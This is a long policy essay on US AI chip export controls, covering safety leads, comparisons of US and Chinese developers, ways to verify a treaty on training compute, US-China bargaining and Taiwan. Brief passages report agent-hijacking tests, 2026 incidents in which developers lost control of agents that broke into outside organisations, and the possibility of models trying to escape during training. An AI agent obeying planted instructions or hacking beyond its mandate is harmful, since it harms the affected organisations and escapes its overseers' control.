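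A supporter of the controls could reply that a lead can matter without anyone mentioning it. If Chinese models had been level with American ones in August, OpenAI's managers might have been less willing to stop, and officials might have pressed them to continue. That is possible, but two weeks is a small part of a seven-month lead and would have been a small part of a four-month one, so these pauses don't show that the extra months from the controls made a difference.

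The government's behaviour counts more clearly against the argument that a lead would buy time for safety. In late September, soon after Amodei had called for a slower pace, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press and CBS News. His administration declined to use its lead for safety even though a prominent developer had asked it to.

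Congress has not used the lead for regulation either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how American politicians and companies use competition with China as an argument against safety rules. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden developers with European-style regulations. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the ban did not become law.

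Politicians used this kind of argument when, by Abiri's own figures, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Supporters of the controls expect the argument to become less persuasive once the lead is comfortable, but it is hard to say how large a lead would persuade someone who finds a tenfold lead too small. People who want to protect a lead may also want a larger one once they have it.

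### Is a lead of a few months worth anything?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, mainly criticizes deregulation rather than chip controls. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should drop safety rules to win the AI race and restore them later. He argues that this makes sense only if a burst of speed creates a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and winning the race brings more security than hasty development destroys.

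Abiri's first argument is that leads in AI don't last. On the Arena website, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Abiri attributes the narrowing to cheaper computation, published research, open models and researchers who change jobs. He concludes that a country that drops its safeguards to gain a lead of a few months accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

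His figures make American leads look shorter than they are. Small percentage gaps on Arena can hide real differences in ability, and a test like MMLU stops distinguishing models once they all score near the top. China's lag, measured in time, did not disappear after his data ended. His conclusion still holds, however, because a seven-month lead is a temporary benefit.

Abiri grants that the bargain might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive advantages. Amodei thinks it could, because he expects AI to speed up its own development at about that time. They agree that leads are short but disagree about how much can happen during one. Both want to keep safeguards, and Amodei wants the lead so that developers have time for them.

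Abiri's argument is still a problem for the case for the controls. If a lead lasts only months, it gives developers only a few months for precautions. Whether that is enough depends on the precaution. OpenAI closed the holes in its test environments in 11 days, and a careful round of testing before a release might take several weeks. Developers could do both even if China were close behind. Learning how to give a very capable system safe goals might take many years, which is longer than any lead that Amodei considers possible. The extra months from the controls matter most for precautions that take between six months and two years, such as his proposed slowdown. They matter less if safety rules delay developers only a little, as Abiri believes is often the case.

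### Comparing Chinese and American developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published some of the clearest evidence that Chinese models are less safe. Besides the test in which a DeepSeek model complied with most malicious requests, CAISI ran a test of "agent hijacking" in 2025, putting malicious instructions into material that an AI agent would read while working for a user. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using the American models.

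CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also runs the export controls, and the Secretary of Commerce presented the results as proof of American superiority. This calls for caution but does not make the measurements wrong. CAISI also ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers, without any filters DeepSeek may use in its app. The tests measure how easily someone can misuse or trick a model, but not whether DeepSeek would notice if one of its models tried to escape during training.

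The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on their overall safety. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta got grades in the D range, as did the Chinese companies Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

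By that measure, the three best American developers are more careful than the Chinese ones, but it is less clear that the United States as a whole is. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and organised a well-known 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so its criteria reflect its own idea of good practice. The experts rely largely on published documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a company that does careful work privately, or reports to a regulator but not to the public, can get a worse grade than it deserves. The index also came out before the incidents of 2026, in which the two companies with the best grades lost control of their own agents.

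Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, gives a more favourable account of China. It reported in 2025 that the number of Chinese research papers on the safety of advanced AI had more than doubled in a year. Also in 2025, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks, with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. In its first tests, which covered dangers including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, the laboratory found that none of the models it tested had crossed a red line.

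Concordia advises Chinese developers and promotes international cooperation on safety, so it also has a point of view. Published papers are evidence of interest in safety, but many come from universities that train no leading models. The framework is voluntary, so a company such as Moonshot can ignore it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments that included testing and safety teams. Outsiders have little means of checking whether the companies keep these commitments, as is also true of the American companies' promises.

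The Chinese government has shown concern about severe risks too. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The framework is guidance without legal force, though, and the binding rules mostly concern other things. As Abiri explains, the 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Officials had planned to require a licence before any release but dropped the plan, apparently to help Chinese developers compete.

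These rules cover services for the Chinese public, so they don't apply when a company trains a model and uses it internally, which is where a loss of control might begin. Still, Chinese officials can demand tests before a company offers a model to the public. In June, the United States had no general federal law that let its officials do the same, so they had to use export rules when they wanted to stop Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but not to pass a test. China therefore has stronger legal powers over releases, though it mostly uses them to control content. The best American developers test more for catastrophic dangers, largely by choice.

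Many Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which add to the risk of misuse. American companies publish them too, but usually keep their most capable models closed. The controls may encourage Chinese companies to publish, since a developer without enough chips to serve its users can let others run the model. But open weights also let outsiders check the models for dangers.

The incidents of 2026 are harder to interpret. Every known case of agents breaking into outside organisations on a large scale involved American developers. These developers may have been careless, or their agents may just have been better at hacking and been given harder tests. The developers also admitted what had happened and let outsiders investigate. No Chinese company has published anything comparable, and no organisation like METR is known to have had similar access to one, so Chinese developers may have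 had fewer accidents or only reported fewer.

On balance, the evidence supports the view that the best American developers are more careful about misuse, but there is little evidence about who would be likelier to lose control of a dangerous system. Differences among American companies also matter for policy. Suppose three American developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, while two careless American ones and one Chinese one each have a 6% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 21.8%. Keeping the Chinese developer out would lower it to 16.8%. Washington could instead lower it to 15.0%, without slowing China, through rules that made the two careless American companies as safe as the other three.

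## Can limits on AI be checked when chips come from separate supply chains?

If the United States and China agreed to limit how large an AI model anyone may train, each would insist on verifying that the other complied, because a country that cheated could pull ahead while its rival kept to the limit. Sastry and colleagues warned that a Chinese supply chain without American involvement could make it harder to govern AI through computing power. How much harder depends on which verification methods need the chipmaker's help.

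### What inspectors would need to know

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears superintelligence built with present methods would wipe out humanity, has drafted a treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitors runs of more than 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban another training run of that size. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site.

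Sixteen is a sensible number because 16 H100s would take almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training project might achieve 40% of that.

To enforce such limits, inspectors must know how many AI chips exist, where they are and what they compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the chips a country declares and any it keeps secret. For declared chips, inspectors must confirm that developers ran the computations they reported, that those computations obeyed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else in the remaining time. They must also check that no large group of chips is missing from the declaration. A government that wanted to cheat would target the easiest check to defeat, so a weakness in any one of these four checks would leave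 the other three with little value.

### Counting chips as they leave the factory

With a single supply chain, much of this work could happen at a few plants. As Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023. Each plant would give every AI chip a serial number, owners would report each transfer to a registry, and inspectors would visit a random sample of owners until the chips were scrapped. MIRI's treaty relies on this concentration of production to track new chips.

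China also has only a few advanced chip plants, and inspectors could count the chips leaving them just as accurately, but only with Beijing's permission. Washington can press TSMC to keep such records without asking China, but it has no practical way to make SMIC do the same. Inspectors would also miss the chips that left the Chinese plants before the agreement.

A single supply chain does not guarantee an accurate chip count either. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, but the high end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling into China is more than five times the low end. Owners hide smuggled chips because the controls prohibit having them. An agreement might persuade some owners to declare their chips by offering them amnesty.

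### From uncertain output to a hidden stock

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before an agreement takes effect, Chinese factories have processed enough silicon to make 8 million H100-equivalents if every processor worked. American analysts know this from sales of materials and equipment, but they don't know the yield. If it was 20%, the factories made 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and if it was 30%, 2.4 million. China declares 1.8 million, and inspectors find every one of them. The declaration is believable, but it could omit as many as 600,000.

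The next table shows what a hidden stock of chips could do in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. The power figures assume 1.25 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which excludes cooling and is probably too low for Huawei's less efficient chips.

| Undeclared H100-equivalents | Share of a stock of 2.4 million | Operations in 100 days | Multiple of MIRI's limit | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 0.01% | 10²⁴ | 1 | 0.4 MW |
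| 10,000 | 0.4% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 35 | 12.5 MW |
| 100,000 | 4% | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 350 | 125 MW |
| 600,000 | 25% | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 2,100 | 750 MW |

Ruling out a secret run just above MIRI's limit would require a chip count accurate to about one in 8,000. No estimate of factory output will ever be that accurate. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, a secret run would need about 290,000 hidden chips, or 12% of the stock, and a fairly good estimate could rule that out. But a limit that high would let developers openly use 250 times as much compute as R1 took. MIRI prefers a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

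Inspectors could narrow the range by reading the factories' yield records. They could also count high-bandwidth memory separately, since an AI processor is little use without memory. Both would require more Chinese cooperation than counting finished chips.

The hidden stock would also become more dangerous over time. If developers needed each year a third of the compute they had needed the year before for the same ability, 10,000 hidden chips could do after two years what would have taken 90,000 at the start. Counting new chips more accurately would not prevent this.

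### Functions built into the chip

Ansari reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rates how close each is to practical use. The table below gives the ratings for the main methods. The ratings for network monitoring and whistleblowers come from Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it can show | Dependence on the chip's maker | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by software | Where a chip is, if it answers | High | Needs engineering but no new science |
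| Counters and certificates in the chip | What a chip has computed | High | Needs research |
| Inspection of declared sites | How many chips a site holds | Low | Usable now |
| Satellite images and power use | Whether a large site exists | Low | Usable now for rough detection |
| Network monitoring | Whether data traffic fits the declared work | Moderate | Not yet built |
| Repeating part of a computation | Whether declared training took place | Moderate | Needs research |
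| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations of any kind | None | Usable now, reliability unknown |

A location check works by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. In practice it will be nearer, because signals move more slowly in cables. With servers in several places, the inspector can work out roughly which country the chip is in. According to research that Ansari cites, a few dozen servers would cover the whole world for less than $1 million over several years.

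This check depends on the maker because the maker puts the secret key in the chip. Inspectors have to believe that nobody else has a copy of the key and that the maker has registered every chip it produced. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not respond, so inspectors would have to treat a missing response as a reason to visit.

More ambitious designs would record what a chip computes. The chip could count its own operations, or issue a signed certificate stating which program and data produced a given model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing chips with a tamper-proof limit on the number of operations they can perform. Huawei has announced or built some of the security features that such functions need, so Chinese chips could in principle support these functions too. It would be hard to persuade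 American inspectors that a Chinese maker had left no secret way around them, or to persuade Chinese inspectors of the same about Nvidia's chips in China.

Even chips from a trusted maker are not yet secure enough. Baker and colleagues point out that individual researchers with little money have broken leading companies' hardware protections. If inspectors found a flaw that software could not fix, the chips would have to be replaced. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

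Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such functions, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. Firms that started at the end of 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034. By then China may be making millions of its own AI chips a year. If dangerous AI arrives before 2030, the loss of built-in checks matters little, because they would have come too late even if China had kept buying from Nvidia. The loss is more serious if dangerous AI arrives in the mid-2030s.

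### Tracking chips for the US government

Chinese officials have been suspicious of built-in functions since at least 2025. On 31 July that year, soon after Washington again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet and data security regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, hidden functions that would let outsiders track the chip or shut it down. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips, but published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or off-switches, and that adding them would help hackers. Beijing was starting to discourage H20 purchases around then, so it may also have had commercial reasons.

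However, lawmakers did advance a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would direct the Commerce Department to require a means of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would also make chip companies report signs of smuggling, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the final version, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not yet law at that point.

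Nvidia had belonged to an industry group that called such tracking untested and perhaps infeasible, but in November 2026 it made tracking compulsory for some customers. Early that month, it required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol their chips in its Fleet Intelligence system to be official partners. At that stage the system did not by default share a chip's location with Nvidia or the US government, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, with physical checks and audits by the US government, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

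To use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a customer installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends basic information about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* reports that each chip signs its readings with a certificate that Nvidia put in it during manufacture. The readings include temperature, power use and network delay. The system has no satellite positioning or remote off-switch. It covered just over 100,000 chips at the end of November. Even if all of them were B200s, they would have had only about 1% of the computing power that the leading chip designers had sold by the spring.

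### Why one country's tracking is a poor basis for a treaty

Fleet Intelligence shows that tracking can work on a commercial scale, at least with customers who cooperate. But it can show whether a chip has ended up in China, which matters to the US government and would matter much less under a treaty. Under US rules, a chip's presence in China is usually a violation, even if the chip is only used to recommend videos, while the owner of the same chip in Texas may use it to train anything. Inspectors under a neutral agreement would apply the same rule in both places, based on what the chip computes.

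If China accepted the American system, an American company would also know where Chinese developers kept their chips, and US officials could audit that company, but China would learn nothing about American data centres. An off-switch would be even less acceptable to China, since Washington could use it in a trade dispute or at the start of a war. Ansari observes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, works with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a reactor.

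Engineers could build a more even-handed version. Baker and colleagues suggest that a chipmaker could give an inspector both countries accept control of a chip's basic software. China could also issue the licences that keep its own chips running, while the other side only observes. Both ideas still require China to trust hardware that an American company designed, and Chinese officials have now seen the technology used mainly to keep chips away from them. They would probably accept checks that don't alter the chip more readily.

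### Checks from outside the chip

Inspectors can count chips in a declared data centre whoever made them. They can open a random sample of servers, compare serial numbers with the register and leave cameras to show whether anyone moves the equipment. If 1% of the listed chips were missing, checking 300 at random would reveal the discrepancy about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the site held 50,000 chips or a million. But inspections take a lot of people, and they don't cover sites that inspectors don't know about.

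Satellites may help to find those sites. In the example above, a site with all 600,000 hidden chips would draw at least 750 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces, and give off nearly all of it as heat, which a government would struggle to hide. A site with 10,000 chips would draw about 12.5 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do, but in 100 days it could still do 35 times as much computation as MIRI's limit allows. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement because a determined government could evade them, for instance by spreading the chips over several sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Nobody knows yet whether this can work for the largest models.

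Power meters are more useful inside a known data centre. If the chips draw more power than the declared work needs, or the work takes suspiciously long, they may be computing something else as well. Inspectors must know how efficient that type of chip is, but they can measure a few samples themselves instead of asking the maker. Ansari writes that software that analyses power use and data traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres. No one has systematically tested how well it works when the operator is trying to fool it. Power readings are also too imprecise to reveal a small secret computation alongside a large declared one.

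Network monitoring gives more detail. Small devices on the cables between servers would record a random sample of the data, and inspectors would compare it with what the declared training should produce. Both countries could publish and use the same simple design, and each could take some of the devices apart to check for hidden functions. A device between racks works with any maker's chips. To capture all the traffic, however, it would have to sit on the fast links between individual chips. Chip companies keep the designs of those links private and would have to change them. Inspectors would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic.

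People who work on AI models can also reveal violations. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to its first Gemini model. Any of them might have noticed if something illegal was going on. Baker and colleagues propose rewards for whistleblowers and regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, so that a government could not simply keep them apart. These methods work with any chip and need little preparation. It is hard to say how well they would work in China, where exposing a state secret can mean a long prison sentence. They would also become less effective everywhere as AI systems take over more of the research and fewer people know what a data centre is doing.

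### Repeating a computation on different chips

A developer could prove that it trained a model as declared by letting an inspector repeat parts of the training. During the run, the developer saves a copy of the model's parameters at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. The inspector picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and compares the result with the next copy. If the developer invented its records or left out part of the data, the results should differ.

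The results differ slightly even when the developer has been honest, because chips round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips split up large sums differently, so they can round differently, and the differences can grow over thousands of steps. Inspectors who use another maker's chips therefore have to accept results that are close but not identical. The more difference they accept, the more easily a false record can pass. Short intervals between saved copies help, because each new start from a saved copy removes the differences that have built up.

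Inspectors could avoid most of this by using the same type of chip as the developer. For an American inspector in China, that would increasingly mean a Huawei chip, and a hidden function in it might produce whatever result the developer had declared. Baker and colleagues suggest several solutions. The developer could rewrite its program for chips that the inspector trusts, which would take work similar to moving from CANN to CUDA. The inspector could also run Huawei chips in a building it controls, with other equipment from suppliers it trusts, and compare test results across several types of chip. Or the inspector could imitate the Huawei chip in software, but one expert told them that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the chip, making it practical only for tiny samples.

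Separate supply chains therefore make this method slower and less exact, but they do not rule it out. Even with a single type of chip, researchers have not yet shown that the method can catch a clever forgery at the scale of the largest training runs.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

People who think separate supply chains matter less can point to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union built their own missiles in their own factories and still verified limits on them. Each watched the other with satellites and, under later treaties, sent inspectors to the other's bases. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, American inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk to check what came out, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. American inspectors could similarly watch the gates of SMIC's plants in China,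 and Chinese inspectors could watch those of TSMC's new plants in Arizona.

This is good evidence that verification does not require a common supplier. But missiles were large, and there were only thousands of them. Chips are more like the nuclear warheads that the two countries kept in storage, which are small and easy to hide, and no treaty ever verified how many either side had. Chips are harder to detect than warheads because they give off no radiation, but easier to detect because they have to run for weeks with thousands of others, which takes power and staff, whereas a stored warhead is ready for use.

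Missile inspectors also had a simpler task once they had found the weapons. A missile of a banned type was illegal wherever it was, so they only had to recognise and count it. Most AI chips do legal work, so inspectors would have to spot dangerous computations while keeping the others private, a problem that thedavidsj could not solve. Missing a violation could also matter more with AI. A few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with thousands each, but one secret training run could produce a model that its owner could copy any number of times and keep even if the chips were destroyed.

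Governments had decades to work out how to verify nuclear agreements. But if the United States and China wanted to limit AI within a few years, the more exact methods of verification would not be ready, so they would have to begin with inspections, power measurements, interviews and spying. These methods could probably detect a secret project with hundreds of thousands of chips, whether Nvidia or Huawei made them, but they could easily miss one with a few thousand.

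## Do the controls obstruct agreement or raise the risk of war?

Even reliable ways to check compliance with an AI agreement would be useless unless the United States and China wanted to make one. Supporters of the controls think a chip shortage makes China more willing to accept limits. Critics think the controls make both countries less willing, and some fear they could also make a war over Taiwan more likely.

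### Two theories of bargaining

According to the leverage theory, the controls give China a reason to end a race it expects to lose, and the United States can offer to lift some of them in return for limits on dangerous AI. According to the parity theory, the two countries can agree only when they are nearly level, because the United States will not give up its lead and China's leaders, having seen their country catch up in one industry after another, will not accept second place.

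A simple calculation shows how both theories could be right. Suppose that continuing the race has a chance r of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing. Otherwise China expects to get a share s of the benefits of AI, and the United States gets the rest. Racing is then worth (1 − r)s to China and (1 − r)(1 − s) to the United States. An agreement that removed the risk and gave China a share a would suit both if a lay between (1 − r)s and 1 − (1 − r)(1 − s). The distance between those two limits is always r. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, the results are:

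| China's expected share if the race continues | Least China would accept | Most the US would concede | Freeze that gives China 20% | Equal limits that give China 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 36% | Suits both | US refuses |
| 30% | 24% | 44% | China refuses | US refuses |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | China refuses | Suits both |

China would accept a freeze if the controls convinced it that it would stay far behind. If China and the United States were near parity, both would accept equal limits. China is probably between those two positions now, and neither simple agreement would work there, although the two countries might still find an unequal compromise.

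China and the United States may also disagree about who is winning. If China expects half the benefits, it will demand at least 40%. If the United States expects China to get only 20%, it will concede at most 36%, so no agreement will suit both. The controls therefore give the United States leverage only if China believes they will keep working, and Huawei's growing output gives China a reason to doubt that.

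The numbers are invented and the calculation leaves out cheating, but it suggests that a shared belief in the danger would help more than a change in the lead. If both countries put the risk at 40%, the acceptable range in the middle row widens to between 18% and 58%, and either simple agreement would fall within it.

History has examples for both theories. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. But in 1922 Japan accepted a treaty that allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, both of which could have outbuilt it. Japan gave notice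 in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. And in 1963, when the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, the Soviets agreed to a ban on testing them above ground. So countries that are behind do sometimes accept limits, but the test ban applied equally to both sides and the naval treaty did not last.

### Has anyone offered chips for safety?

There is no public record of an American offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents, but the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

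Washington has eased controls in exchange for trade concessions. In July 2025 it lifted new restrictions on chip-design software as part of a trade deal, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales to Chinese supplies of rare-earth magnets. Officials also had an opportunity to bring up AI safety when they drafted the conditions for H200 sales. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that Nvidia passed the proposed conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance and its lawyer then explained the companies' views to American agencies. The known conditions concern volume, revenue and national security.

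Offering H200s might not achieve much now. Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" from China for the chip (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Beijing would probably value high-bandwidth memory and remote access more, since its negotiators asked for the memory in 2025 and its commerce ministry protested as soon as Washington restricted remote access.

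The leverage theory also depends on the American government wanting limits. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, told CNBC that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If that remains the policy, China's willingness to accept limits would not be enough to produce an agreement.

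### What the two governments have agreed

The talks so far have dealt with communication and general principles.

| Meeting | What both governments have supported | What remained disputed or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Discussing the risks of AI | China objected to American restrictions; the US raised Chinese misuse of AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | How either could check |
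| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents to report |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human control of AI, in general terms | Whether they agreed on a rule for military operations |

The best evidence for critics who think the controls obstruct agreement comes from the first government talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva. Chinese officials used the talks to complain about American restrictions, the two sides issued no joint statement, and they held no second round while President Biden was in office. Yet six months after the talks, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the United States had tightened the chip controls in October 2023 and had not relaxed them since.

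In 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced promises to improve communication on AI risks, along with a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of trade, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The AI dialogue began shortly before the Washington summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports an announcement by China's commerce ministry that the two countries had held a first session as part of their regular trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. After the summit, the White House and China's State Council published almost identical descriptions of the dialogue and the incident channel, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But the White House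 announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text kept "AI".

The channel could still be useful. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese computers by accident, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as an act of war. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither government had specified which incidents were serious enough to report or what a report should contain. Bessent said in a November speech that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would address much of the critics' complaint that rival programmes never share what they learn. The two governments scheduled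 the next session for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

### The Shenzhen meeting

Washington restricted remote access to chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent's own department had helped write the rule. The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, Global Times reported. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader, and China's account of the meeting did not mention the chip restrictions.

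The following day, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which he considered one of the trip's main achievements. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. According to Rediff (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had asked for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the American side had not explained what counts as involvement. A commander might have to approve every strike, or might approve an operation once and leave the rest to machines.

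The Shenzhen meeting is evidence that tighter controls don't make talks impossible, but weaker evidence that they do no harm, because China had other reasons to stay friendly. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, thinks officials in Beijing blame the new curbs on divisions within the administration and see Trump as their best hope of stopping more. Officials there may also doubt that the rule will have much effect. Days after the summit, Trump helped Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, return as head of Nvidia, and ChinaTalk then questioned whether the Commerce Department would enforce the rule. China might react differently if its companies actually lost their rented chips in February.

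None of these meetings tested either bargaining theory directly, because neither government is known to have proposed limiting the other's most capable AI. The two governments had to give up very little to promise warnings and human control. A ceiling on training would require them to give up far more, and the controls could matter more in negotiations over one.

### China's leverage over minerals

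China has its own chokepoints. The day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials. Manufacturers use these in chips, satellites and weapons. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36% of its mined antimony.

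In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China also restricted exports of seven rare-earth elements, and it broadened those controls in October. The measures helped make Washington back down in that year's trade war. In November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the minerals ban for a year.

The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026. On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures over remote access, China extended it to 27 January 2027. China's ban on supplying the American military stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that the general licensing rules also remained. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the wider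 trade truce expires on 10 January and that, the day after China's extension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

China therefore chose not to use its most obvious countermeasure in November, but this extension is for only two months, while the previous one was for a year. This countermeasure weakens the leverage theory. If China can threaten American factories with a gallium shortage, Washington may have to use its leverage over chips to get minerals, as it did in 2025, and have less to offer in negotiations over AI safety.

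### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and has not ruled out taking by force. A war would probably stop production even if the factories were undamaged, because they need foreign machines, materials and engineers. As long as China depends on those chips, it has a reason not to attack. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* warns that the controls could weaken this deterrent. They push China to do without Taiwanese chips while the United States still needs them, so Chinese leaders might conclude that a war would hurt the United States more than China.

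The controls also leave Washington less able to deter an attack on Taiwan by threatening to cut off China's access to the best AI chips, since it has already done so. But an attack would still put China's supply of other chips at risk. Taiwan makes huge numbers of older chips for cars, machinery and household goods, and the controls don't cover most of them. China would also risk military defeat and the loss of its biggest export markets, which probably matter more to its leaders than any kind of chip.

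Exclusion might also give China a motive to attack Taiwan. China would have little hope of capturing TSMC's factories there in working order, but stopping them could deprive American developers of most of their new AI chips while Huawei kept producing. This would not help China much today. At the output Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Huawei would need 26 years to match what Nvidia makes in one, and American companies would keep the chips they already have. The motive would be stronger in the 2030s if Huawei had reached Epoch's optimistic forecast by then, and weaker if TSMC's Arizona plants were making much of the American supply.

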